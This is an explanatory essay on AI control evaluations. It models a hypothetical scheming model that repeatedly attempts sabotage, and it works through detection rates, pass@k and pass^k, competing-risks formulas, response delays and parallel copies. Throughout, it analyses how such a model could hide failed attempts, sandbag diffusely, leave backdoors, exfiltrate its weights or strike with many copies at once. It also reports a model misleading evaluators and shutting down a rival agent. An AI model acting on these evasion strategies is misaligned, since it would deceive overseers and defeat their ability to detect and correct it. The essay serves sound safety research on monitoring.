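# Repeated sabotage attempts in AI control evaluations: one success against staying hidden every time

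## Why might one success be enough, and why must every attempt stay hidden?

An AI control evaluation tests whether a developer's safeguards would prevent harm even if the AI model they surround were trying to cause it. These tests address the concern that a model might scheme, which means pursuing aims its developers do not share while hiding that it is doing so. Evaluators can run such a test without believing that today's models scheme. They assume bad intentions for the exercise, usually have a model or a person play the saboteur, and look at how much harm the safeguards fail to prevent.

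A company might put a model to work on its own code, fixing bugs, writing new features and setting up experiments, with the access those jobs need. If each job takes an hour and the model works around the clock, it will do roughly 4,400 jobs in six months. A hundred copies would do about 440,000. This is close to present practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out research, including work on AI safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

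Suppose the model in this company is a schemer. It does nearly all of its jobs honestly, because honest work keeps it deployed, but on a few occasions it tries to cause a particular harm. Each of those occasions is an attempt, and an attempt succeeds if the harm occurs. An attempt is detected only if somebody notices it, believes it is a real attempt, and acts on it. A warning does not count as detection if nobody reads it, or if an engineer reads it and files it as an ordinary bug.

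Many attempts would fail without being detected. For example, the harmful code might not run, or a routine check might remove it for unrelated reasons. Such a silent failure leaves the model free to try again on a later job. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly describes attempts as ending in a win, a loss or a continued deployment.

### Two claims about one deployment

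The company must stop every attempt if a single success is enough to cause the full harm. If it blocks ninety-nine and the hundredth works, the harm is as bad as if the first had worked. People who defend computer networks have long complained that they must stop every attack because an attacker needs to get lucky only once.

The model, in turn, must stay undetected on every attempt that fails. A company that catches one attempt can withdraw the model's access, shut down all its copies and search months of logs for earlier attempts. Because all the copies share the same training, evidence against one is evidence against the rest, so the model can lose thousands of future chances if one attempt is caught.

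The company must stop every attempt, and the model must keep every failure hidden. Both can be true because the first requirement concerns whether the harm occurs, while the second concerns whether anybody finds out and responds. Both apply however the six months go. The model might make nine attempts that fail unnoticed and then succeed on the tenth. Or three attempts might fail unnoticed before a reviewer sees what is going on during the fourth and the company pulls the model out. Or the model could try a handful of times, with no success and nobody noticing, until the six months run out. The probability of each outcome, and in particular of a success before detection, depends on how often attempts succeed and how often the company detects them.

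A safeguard can meet one of these needs without meeting the other. An access rule that blocks a file transfer prevents a leak, but if the block alerts nobody, the model can try a different route tomorrow. A reviewer who reads last week's logs may discover a leak too late to prevent it. A company that counts only blocked attempts therefore knows little about how safe it is, because the count includes both failures that ended the danger and failures that left the model able to try again.

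The model's task is slightly easier than this suggests, for two reasons. First, if the harm is irreversible, the model only has to hide its failed attempts, because discovering the successful one afterwards doesn't help the company. Second, detection threatens the model only to the extent that the company is willing to act on what it sees.

A developer's safety argument already relies on that second point. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that safeguards would probably contain catastrophic harm from most reversible threats arising in the company's internal use of its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarises the supporting argument as the claim that, to succeed even once, a model would have to think about sabotage so much that somebody would catch it at least once. He doubts this because developers already see and tolerate a good deal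 of misbehaviour in their models, and he asks whether real sabotage would look different enough to stand out. If it would not, somebody may well notice an attempt without believing it is sabotage, and the model would carry on.

Evidence on how hard it is to stay hidden is mixed. A researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent weeks inside Anthropic standing in for a hostile model. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost at once if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Present-day models do much of their planning in text that the company can read, so preparing an attempt may be harder to hide than carrying it out.

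### Harms that one success completes

The clearest example is a leak. A model with access to the company's most closely guarded training methods puts the essential details into a document that goes to someone outside the company. Once that person has read it, shutting the model down can't make the information secret again. Researchers in the field often call a harm that takes only one success a concentrated failure.

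The consequences of a failed leak depend on whether it raises suspicion. If an editor happens to cut the sensitive paragraph in a routine edit and thinks no more of it, the model has lost one opportunity out of thousands. If the editor wonders why the paragraph was there and the company investigates, the model may never handle a confidential document again. A patient schemer would therefore wait until an attempt was likely to work, or until a failure would pass for carelessness. We would expect long stretches of good behaviour from such a model, but also from a model with no bad aims.

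Some harms that take only one success are less final than a leak. For example, one false experimental result could lead the company to adopt an unsafe method. Few experiments matter that much, but for one that does, a single act of sabotage would be enough. The model would also have to keep the sabotage hidden, at least until the company had acted on the result, because a researcher who repeated the experiment in time would undo the damage. Detecting sabotage afterwards therefore helps much more against a false result than against a leaked secret, where it is almost useless. Anthropic's August report makes a related distinction, with separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats.

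### Harms that need an unbroken chain

Other harms take many steps. To run a copy of itself outside the company's control, a model would need its own weights (the very large set of numbers that makes up a trained model), a way to move them, computers to run them on and a way to pay for those computers. Each of these requires several smaller actions. Suppose the plan has twenty steps, all of which must work and go unseen.

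Now give the company a rather weak monitor, one that detects any given step with a probability of 10%. The model gets through a single step unseen nine times out of ten, which sounds comfortable. If the steps are independent of one another, the chance of getting through all twenty is

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (twenty times) = 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12,

or about 12%. The steps also have to work. If each one has a 90% chance of doing what the model intended, and this too is independent, the chance that all twenty both work and stay unseen falls to about 1.5%. Working backwards, a model that wanted a 90% chance of finishing the plan unseen could afford a detection rate of only about half a percent per step.

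That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that detection at each step is independent. A monitor that fails to recognise a trick on Monday will probably fail to recognise it on Tuesday. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that the monitor understands the model's method and catches the first step, and a 90% chance that it never understands it. Each step taken alone still has a 10% chance of detection, but the whole chain now stays hidden with a probability of 90% instead of 12%. Real monitoring presumably falls somewhere between these two cases, and the company cannot learn where from a test that measures detection one step at a time.

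The calculation also has an error in the other direction. It assumes that a step can be detected only when the model takes it, but many steps leave traces. A user account that the model creates at step three still exists at step eighteen, and an administrator may find it in the meantime. Early steps have to stay hidden until the plan is complete, so for long plans the model's true odds can be worse than a figure of 10% per step suggests.

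A failed step in a chain sets the model back more than a failed leak does, even when nobody notices. The model has to find another way or give up the plan, and its earlier steps may be wasted. If someone does detect the failed step, investigators can follow the traces back to the earlier ones.

### Harms that build up

The remaining kind, cumulative harm, has no decisive moment. Suppose a model helps with hundreds of AI safety experiments and does slightly worse work than it could in each, by tuning a promising method less carefully or by stopping the search for a fault too early. No single result is badly wrong, but after a year the company knows less than it should about how to control its models and doesn't realize it.

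A single failed attempt at sabotage does the model little harm. If a colleague spots a poorly tuned experiment and redoes it, the model loses one small contribution out of hundreds. Being noticed does little harm either, because weak work often has innocent causes. A pattern across many experiments is more dangerous to the model. Suppose it runs 400 experiments and lowers the measured success of each by two percentage points, while honest results vary by about five points from one run to the next. Nobody could see the damage in a single experiment. In the average over all 400, however, the random variation shrinks to a quarter of a point (five divided by the square root of 400), and the two-point shift is eight times that. Someone who knew what honest work would have scored could hardly miss it, but a company that has given all such work to the same model may have no honest score to compare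 with.

Both Anthropic and its critics treat this kind of harm as a weak spot. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission acknowledges that the company leaves some internal and external deployments unmonitored, and that its monitors may miss misbehaviour that is subtle or thinly spread. The August report makes a separate argument about "diffuse sandbagging", which means holding back effort across many tasks. thezvi agrees that people would probably catch conscious sandbagging over time, but he is much less sure about work that is poor because the model lacks motivation, which he thinks already happens to some extent. He does not think the effects are yet large enough to be a serious problem on their own.

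Actual plans can mix the three kinds, and several of the eight pathways to catastrophe in Anthropic's August report don't fit neatly into one. One pathway is a "persistent rogue internal deployment", a copy of the model that keeps running inside the company without oversight. Setting it up takes a chain of steps, and afterwards it must stay hidden for as long as it runs. Another is a backdoor, a concealed weakness in code that a model leaves for a later misaligned model to use. One backdoor may be enough, but it does no harm until the later model uses it, and until then anybody who reads the code may find it.

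### Why the outside attacker has it easier

A criminal who sends a thousand fraudulent emails to a bank's staff loses nothing when 999 of them fail. If the bank blocks the address, it still doesn't know who is behind it, and the criminal opens a new one. The bank therefore has to stop every email, because the criminal needs only one to succeed.

Suppose such an attacker follows the twenty-step plan, with the same 12% chance of completing it undetected if every step otherwise works. Each time the bank discovers the plan, the attacker starts again under another name, so the chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 73%. A model inside a company has the same 12% chance on its first try, but it gets no other try if discovery ends its deployment. The model does have the advantages of an insider, since it already has legitimate access, knows the company's systems well, and works where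 people expect to see it.

The two cases differ in the penalty for being caught, which the company controls. If engineers respond to a detected attempt by correcting the bad code and handing the job back to the same model, the insider can retry without penalty, just as an outsider can. A delay between detecting an attempt and stopping the model has a similar but smaller effect, because other copies can keep acting in the meantime.

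### What developers conclude about current models

The two claims matter mainly because developers do not say that every current model is known to be harmless or known to be dangerous. Their published view is that the risk is small, though it has risen slightly over the past year.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the first full assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. They knew of no comparable document from another leading developer. They set a high bar for sabotage risk, defining it as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. The full text (Anthropic, 2025) excludes harms in which human wrongdoers play the central part, and lesser faults such as flattering users or writing code that merely games its tests.

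Bowman and colleagues, who looked mainly at Claude Opus 4, judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage while avoiding detection. Only the second claim concerns control, and it amounts to saying that the model would have failed to stay hidden. They did not consider these general claims sufficient on their own, so they also examined the most plausible routes to sabotage one by one. An internal team and METR reviewed the work, and both accepted their assessment of the risk but doubted parts of the argument for it.

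In February 2026 Anthropic reached almost the same verdict on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, calling the risk "very low but not negligible." METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report and agreed with the conclusion, but found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. METR added that it would have been less confident had the model not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of capability. Those weeks are decent evidence against careless sabotage but weaker evidence against careful sabotage, because failed attempts that nobody noticed would not have produced any incidents to report.

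METR has since studied the question at other companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise, begun that same month, that assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its assessment of misalignment risk one step, from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, an article from a Japanese technology publisher. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable model, "Model 2", that Anthropic uses only internally. ITmedia links the change to behaviour in deliberately extreme tests. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes misled evaluators about the quality of its work, and it shut down a rival agent when several agents were competing in one workspace. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's individual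 claims still add up to a very low risk, and the company chose "low" because it had become less certain of them, which he thinks was the right choice.

The August report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to plan and act against oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. For example, months of monitoring without a serious catch would be good evidence that a model had made few attempts if it could not hide its failures, but very weak evidence if it could.

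METR has reviewed this report too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says in a heading that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. Outside reviewers have thus agreed with Anthropic's rating each time but criticized the reasoning behind it. Their agreement is some evidence for the rating, but reviewers who work from the company's own account are poorly placed to discover attempts that the company missed.

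The rating has stayed at "low" for a still newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, even though Anthropic found its covert capabilities stronger than those of earlier models. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the company accepts that this weakens its case that the model has no serious hidden misalignment, but not enough to overturn the conclusion. It treats the claim that its safeguards would probably contain an attempt as unchanged. That is hard to follow unless the increase was very small, because the claim rests on the expectation that a model which keeps trying will slip up where somebody can see it, and a model that is better at hiding will slip up less often.

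## What do pass@k and pass^k measure?

Pass@k (read "pass at k") is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. AI researchers developed these standard measures to find out how useful models are, but they also apply to repeated sabotage attempts. Pass@k applies to whether at least one of a saboteur's attempts will work, and pass^k to whether the saboteur will stay hidden every time.

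Suppose every attempt at a task has the same probability p of success and no attempt affects another. The chance that all k attempts fail is then (1 − p)^k, which gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With a single attempt, both equal p, the chance of success per attempt. With more attempts, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, both quickly. If p is 30%, pass@5 is 83% and pass^5 is 0.2%.

In a control evaluation, "success" normally means the saboteur's success, so a high pass@k is bad for the company. The company needs to stop every attempt, and the chance that its safeguards hold k times in a row is 1 minus the saboteur's pass@k. The model must stay hidden every time, and the chance that it does has the form of pass^k, with "nobody detected it" in place of "it succeeded".

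### Where the two measures came from

Pass@k became standard through work on programming. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs, and tested it on 164 short problems. They ran each program against unit tests, small automatic checks of whether code behaves correctly, because many different programs can do the same job and comparing the text with a reference answer would have been a poor test. They took pass@k from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

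That gain helps a programmer only if something can pick out the program that works. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k describes the case where an oracle that already knows the unit tests picks the best of k samples. A model attempting a leak needs no oracle, because a successful attempt does harm whether or not the model knows which one worked. Pass@k therefore fits harms that take only one success better than it fits everyday programming.

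Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested customer-service agents that changed orders or flight bookings for a simulated customer while following a company's written rules. A shop can't let its agent handle a return eight times and keep the best result, so they proposed pass^k, which, unlike pass@k, measures how consistently an agent succeeds over k attempts. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, completed just over 60% of the retail tasks on an average attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but the gap between average and consistent success remains.

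### Estimating both from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows p for a real task, so evaluators run the task n times, count c successes and work from those counts. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. The standard estimators for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and a benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks.

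Both formulas count groups of k runs. If a task has 10 runs, 3 of which succeeded, and k is 2, the runs form 45 different pairs. Both runs succeeded in 3 of these pairs, so pass^2 is 7%. Exactly one run succeeded in another 21, so at least one succeeded in 24 of the 45 pairs, and pass@2 is 53%.

Putting the observed rate of 30% into the earlier formulas as if it were the true rate gives 51% for pass@k and 9% for pass^k. Squaring the observed rate is equivalent to drawing two runs with replacement, so the same run can be drawn twice, and its two outcomes then always match. This makes double successes and double failures look more common than they are, so on average the shortcut understates pass@k and overstates pass^k. The estimators that count pairs average over all pairs of different runs, and each such pair is a fair sample of two fresh attempts. They are therefore unbiased, which means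 that their average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value.

Chen and colleagues rejected the most direct method, drawing exactly k samples per problem and checking whether any works, because its results vary too much from one experiment to the next. They instead drew 200 samples per problem and estimated pass@k for k up to 100. They found that the shortcut still has some error even when n is more than five times k. Their own method requires k to be no larger than n, so eight runs can't give an unbiased estimate of pass@100.

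### How the choice can reverse a ranking

In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) ran four recent models through 50 simulated banking tasks, eight times each. The models had to reconcile records, obtain approvals and move money. In half the tasks the model received a single assignment, and in the other half it also dealt with a simulated manager who supplied information and changed the instructions. A run passed only if it met every requirement.

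| Setting (25 tasks each) | Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single assignment | Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 19 | 0 |
| Single assignment | Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 17 | 6 |
| Single assignment | Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 20 | 1 |
| Single assignment | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 20 | 8 |
| With manager | Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 19 | 1 |
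| With manager | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 18 | 2 |
| With manager | Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 22 | 0 |
| With manager | GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 14 | 5 |

On single assignments, Gemini passed 19 of the 25 tasks at least once but none every time, while Opus passed 17 at least once and 6 every time. The results for individual tasks confirm both counts. Gemini therefore leads on pass@8, 76% to 68%, and Opus leads on pass^8, 24% to 0%. In the setting with a manager, the order of all four models reverses.

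Gemini's pass^8 is zero because, when estimated from eight runs, the measure counts only tasks passed in all eight. Gemini passed six of the tasks seven times out of eight, and one more success on each would have given it the same score as Opus. The gap is narrower on pass^4, where Gemini scores 13% and Opus 27%. Which model leads on pass@k also depends on k. Opus has the higher average on one attempt, but Rupawalla's figures imply that Gemini is already slightly ahead on pass@2, by 53% to 51%.

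Some of the failures had little to do with luck. One task was to divide assets among three business partners. Opus passed in all eight runs. Gemini failed every time and paid out the same wrong amounts, apparently because it left a $275 debt out of the shares. More attempts would probably not have helped Gemini.

The benchmark is too small to show which model is the more reliable banker. Rupawalla treats the differences in the setting with a manager as inconclusive, AI models did part of the grading, and Grok, one of the four models being compared, also played the manager. Still, the reversal did occur in the recorded runs, and anyone who had seen only one of the two columns would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

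Training can also change one measure while barely changing the other. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. The model's average pass rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of the five business areas, and its pass^k scores rose too. But the change in pass@5 was within statistical error, and pass@20 was almost identical. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do. If the tasks had been acts of sabotage, an evaluator who looked only at pass@20 would have missed that the model had become more dangerous.

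### Why an average rate cannot simply be raised to a power

Pass@k can't be calculated from an average success rate alone, which is all that many reports give. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and a model always fails one and always passes the other. Its average and its pass@10 are both 50%, because more attempts don't help on the task it always fails. A second model passes each task half the time. Its average is also 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9% (1 − 0.5^10). On pass^10, the first model scores 50% and the second 0.1%.

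Whenever tasks differ in difficulty, putting the true average success rate into the formulas overstates pass@k and understates pass^k. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. One agent had an average success rate of 34.4%. Putting that average into the formulas would give a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%, but the agent's actual scores were 52.9% and 15.5%. Milletarì and Kundu advise calculating the measure for each task and then averaging the results.

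The right calculation for sabotage depends on whether the model keeps attempting the same kind of job. Suppose an evaluation has 20 kinds of job, and the saboteur always succeeds at one and never at the other 19, for an average success rate of 5%. If the model picks one kind at random and sticks to it, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is still only 5%. If it instead gets a new, randomly chosen kind for each attempt, the chance rises to 64% (1 − 0.95^20), and raising the average failure rate to a power is correct because the job is redrawn each time. A model that can recognise the vulnerable kind needs only one attempt. A benchmark's pass@k holds the task fixed, so it applies to a model that sticks to one kind of job.

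### What counts as a separate attempt

Both measures predict the results of new attempts only if those attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed at a given task. Test runs come close to this when evaluators reset the environment each time, but the formulas produce a number even when these conditions aren't met. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that current implementations use the number of unit tests in the formula where the number of runs belongs. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 98%, although it is a single attempt that failed. In their experiment, this mistake raised the average pass@5 from 0.04 to 0.97. The data were synthetic, so the experiment shows how large the error can be but not how common it is. A control evaluator would make the same mistake by counting twenty actions within one sabotage run as twenty attempts.

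Attempts are less likely to be independent in deployment than in a test, because a saboteur with access to its old notes may learn from a failure and so be more likely to succeed next time. Varying the attempts can also help. Chen and colleagues found that the best "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was higher for pass@100 than for pass@1, because more varied samples are more likely to include one that works. An evaluation that repeats a single sabotage plan may therefore understate what a saboteur could achieve with several different plans.

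Bjarnason and colleagues found that the lowest and highest scores in ten runs of the benchmark with identical settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent set-up. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which should in theory remove the randomness. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and small early differences grew into different strategies. An evaluator who runs each task once can't tell whether a change of two or three points reflects a better safeguard or luck.

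More runs of the same tasks do not make up for having too few tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu calculated a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) of 7.3 percentage points for the average success rate. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks would have given 2.5 points and made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

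### What zero successes in n runs show

If a model fails in all n runs of a task, the estimates of pass@k and its standard error are both zero for every k up to n. The standard error is zero because the usual calculation uses the observed rate in place of the unknown true one, and the runs contain no variation from which to judge the error. Milletarì and Kundu warn that these zero estimates do not establish that the true probability is zero.

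A task with a true success rate of 5% produces no successes in eight runs about 66% of the time, giving an estimate of 0%. Otherwise, the estimate is at least 12.5%, so no single eight-run experiment can give an estimate close to 5%, even though the average over many such experiments is exactly right. Eight failures are still evidence against high rates, since a task with a 50% success rate would produce them only once in 256 experiments. Working out which lower rates they rule out requires separately calculating a bound on the true rate.

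Larger samples can miss rarer events in the same way. One of the example problems in Chen and colleagues' paper had a success probability of 0.5% per sample. A set of 200 samples would contain no success about 37% of the time, yet the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is 39%. Perfect records can also mislead. A model with a 90% success rate has a 43% chance of passing eight times out of eight, so Opus may occasionally fail some of the tasks it passed every time.

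### Neither measure records detection

Pass@k and pass^k count each attempt as a success or a failure and treat all failures alike. In Rupawalla's benchmark, 41 runs included payments that were unapproved or differed from the approved amount. These runs scored zero, as did runs whose worst error was in a required calculation. Neither metric records this difference or whether anyone noticed the failure, though both would matter a great deal to a bank.

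Pass@2 is the same whether or not failed sabotage attempts are detected. For the ten runs with three successes, it is 53%, which is the model's chance of at least one success in two tries if every failure goes undetected. If the company detects every failure and stops the model at once, the chance is 30%.

An evaluator could instead count each undetected attempt as a success and calculate pass^k. That gives the chance of staying hidden k times, but it no longer shows whether the harm occurred. Reporting the numbers of successes and detections isn't enough either, because the totals don't show which attempts were detected. Suppose three of the ten runs succeeded and reviewers detected three. If the three detected runs were all failures, the model would have risked losing its access before it succeeded. If they were the three successes, all seven failures went undetected, and the model could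 have kept trying until the harm was done. To calculate the probability of success before detection, the evaluator has to record whether each attempt succeeded and whether anybody detected it.

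## How likely is a success before the first detection?

When a model makes repeated sabotage attempts and one success is enough to cause the harm, the outcome depends on whether the model succeeds before the company first detects an attempt. Each attempt has three possible outcomes: it succeeds, with probability s; it fails and the company detects it, with probability c; or it fails undetected, with probability 1 − s − c. A successful attempt counts as a success even if the company detects it afterwards.

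The calculation starts with four simplifying assumptions: the company stops the model for good as soon as it detects an attempt, s and c are the same for any model the company might have, attempts come one after another, and the model learns nothing from its failures. All four are doubtful, and dropping them changes the answer considerably.

### From one attempt to fifty

Let P be the probability that the model succeeds before the company detects anything, with no limit on the number of attempts. The first attempt succeeds with probability s. With probability c the company detects it, and the model never succeeds. Otherwise the attempt fails silently, and the model is back where it started, with the same chance P as before. Therefore

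P = s + (1 − s − c) × P

Moving everything that contains P to the left gives (s + c) × P = s, and so

P = s / (s + c)

Silent failures don't affect this probability because they delay the outcome without favouring either side. Only the ratio of s to c matters. If s is 2% and c is 10%, the model's chance of succeeding before its first detection is 2/12, or about 17%. The chance would be the same if s were 0.2% and c were 1%, but reaching an outcome would take about ten times as many attempts on average.

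With only k attempts, the model may run out before either event happens. The chance that all k fail silently is (1 − s − c)^k, so the chance that at least one attempt is decisive is 1 minus that. Whenever the first decisive attempt comes, it is a success with probability s/(s + c). Multiplying the two gives

success before detection within k attempts = s/(s + c) × [1 − (1 − s − c)^k]

For 50 attempts, the term in brackets is 1 − 0.88^50, or 99.8%, so the probability of a success before the first detection is 16.6%, which still rounds to 17%. The company has an 83.2% chance of detecting an attempt first, and in the remaining 0.2% of cases neither happens.

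Adding up each attempt's contribution gives the same total. The first attempt contributes 2 percentage points, the second 1.8 (2% times the 88% chance that the first failed undetected), the third 1.5, and so on. The first ten attempts account for 12 of the 17 points, so most of the risk comes early.

### Four figures for the same model

An evaluator could truthfully describe this model with any of four very different percentages.

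| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is one attempt to succeed? | s | 2% |
| How likely is at least one success in 50 attempts if nobody ever stops the model? | 1 − 0.98^50 | 64% |
| How likely is the company to detect none of 50 attempts? | 0.90^50 | 0.5% |
| How likely is a success before the company detects any attempt? | (2/12) × (1 − 0.88^50) | 17% |

The 64% is the model's pass@50, which ignores detection. The 0.5% understates the risk because it is the chance of staying hidden through all fifty attempts, and the model only has to stay hidden until it succeeds. A model that succeeds on its sixth attempt has had to hide only five failures. For the same reason, multiplying 64% by 0.5% gives a risk of 0.3%, which is about fifty times too low.

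As attempts accumulate, pass@k keeps rising past 64%, while the chance of success before detection levels off at 17%. The two figures are 18% and 12% after ten attempts, and 98% and 17% after 200. In a long deployment, then, the number of attempts hardly matters as long as detection stops the model.

Better detection can't reduce the risk below s, because the model always gets its first attempt. Even a company that detected every failed attempt would face a 2% risk here, and to get below that it would have to make attempts less likely to work.

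### The same problem in medicine

Statisticians know this kind of race as a problem of competing risks. It arises when one event prevents another, as when a patient in a cancer study dies of a heart attack first. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, give the formula for two events that occur at constant rates λ1 and λ2 in continuous time:

probability of event 1 by time t = λ1/(λ1 + λ2) × (1 − exp(−(λ1 + λ2) × t))

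Rates of 0.02 and 0.10 over 50 units of time again give 17%. Meir and Gorfine (2023), in *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization*, set out the discrete-time version and applied it to 25,170 intensive-care stays that could end in discharge home, a transfer or death. Their formula lets the probabilities change at every step, and it reduces to the result for k attempts when those probabilities are constant.

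Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, recommend thinking of the process in two stages. The sum of the rates determines when the first event happens, and the ratio of the rates at that moment determines which event it is. In the sabotage example, each attempt has a 12% chance of ending in either a success or a detection, and detection is five times as likely as success.

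Medical researchers often ignore the competing event. If they treat patients who die of something else as if they had left the study, they overestimate the risk of the disease. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 recent studies in prominent journals and found problems with competing risks in 35. Presenting the 64% as the danger from a monitored model would be the same error.

They also warn that the risk in a hypothetical world without the competing event depends on how one removes that event. This applies to a pass@50 measured with the monitors off. If the model can tell that the monitors are off, it may try bolder methods, and its success rate per attempt may no longer be 2%.

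A higher event rate always means a higher risk when only one kind of event can happen, but not when events compete, as *Estimation of the adjusted cause‐specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models* explains. If the model becomes more cautious, so that its success rate per attempt falls from 2% to 1% and its detection rate from 10% to 2%, the chance of success before detection in 50 attempts rises from 17% to 26%, though an evaluator who tracked only the success rate would report an improvement.

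The number of saboteurs caught can also be misleading. Koller and colleagues describe a hypothetical trial in which a treatment halves the death rate from one disease and has no effect on other causes of death. More patients eventually die of those other causes because more of them live long enough to do so. Similarly, if the company makes its systems harder to damage and s falls to 1% while c stays at 10%, the share of saboteurs that it catches before they succeed rises from 83% to 91%, even though its monitoring has not improved.

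### When the company takes time to respond

Nobody can stop a model at the instant of detection. Call the response delay d, the number of further attempts the model can make between the first detected attempt and the moment the company stops it. During that time more detections make no difference, so the model's chance of at least one success is simply 1 − (1 − s)^d. The full risk is

P(success before the model is stopped) = P(success comes first) + P(detection comes first) × [1 − (1 − s)^d]

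If 20 more attempts are possible, the bracket is 33%, and the total is 17% + 83% × 33%, or 44%. A delay of 11 attempts is enough to double the original risk. (The formula allows the extra attempts to run past the fiftieth. Cutting them off there changes the 44% by less than half a point.)

In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, a study of 2026 security incidents with AI agents, Raftari (2026) calls this problem intervention latency. An agent may reach its target before the alert, the reviewer's decision and the stop mechanism take effect. Raftari recommends comparing the shortest observed time to harm with the time needed to raise an alert and stop the agent under a realistic workload. For actions with serious consequences, Raftari recommends holding the action until a check is complete. Unlike faster shutdown, this also helps with the first attempt.

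Raftari also proposes a risk formula that multiplies the probability and impact of a breach by the expected time before containment. When a single success is enough to cause the harm, risk grows in proportion to time only while the delay is short. The first 20 extra attempts add 28 percentage points to the probability of harm, but the next 20 add only 18, because the harm may already have happened by then.

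Some alerts never lead to a response. Raftari describes monitoring that picked up port scanning (probing computers for ways in) about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but the evaluation carried on. An alert like that belongs with the silent failures, because counting it as a detection with a long delay would overstate c.

### Many copies at once

The delay, d, is measured in attempts, so it depends on how many copies of the model are running. If a company needs two days to shut a model down and a single copy makes one attempt a day, d is 2 and the risk is about 20%. With ten copies, d is 20 and the risk is 44%, even though the shutdown still takes two days.

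Shutting down the copy that misbehaved may not prevent further attempts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs several sub-agents that may keep working after the orchestrator is stopped. The proposed controls include a shutdown signal that passes from the orchestrator to its sub-agents, time limits on each agent, and caps on how many agents can run at once. A cap helps even if the shutdown fails, because it limits how many attempts the remaining agents can make.

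If 50 copies each make one attempt at the same moment, catching one can't prevent the others, and the chance of a success returns to the full 64%. With five waves of ten, the chance falls in between, at 25%. Each wave has an 18% chance of including a success and a 28% chance of passing with neither a success nor a detection.

These figures assume that the copies succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely if they all use the same trick. In the extreme case, 50 identical attempts against the same weakness all work or all fail, so together they have the same 2% chance of success as one attempt. Coordination is also difficult. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* points out that a plan shared among several copies may fizzle out without anyone catching it, because a later copy doesn't notice that an earlier one has started, or knows something that makes the opportunity look poor.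 A simultaneous strike is therefore most worrying when the copies can communicate and try different methods.

### When some models are invisible to the monitor

The risk can be much higher than an average detection rate of 10% implies. Suppose that training could have produced two kinds of schemer, equally likely, and that the company can't tell which it has. The monitor detects 20% of the attempts by one kind and none by the other, so the average is still 10%. Over 50 attempts, the risk is 2/22, or 9%, with the first kind and 64% with the second, because the second kind's attempts are never interrupted. The company's overall risk is the average of the two, about 36%, which is more than double the 17% calculated from the average detection rate.

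The chance of no detection in 50 attempts changes even more, from 0.5% to 50%.

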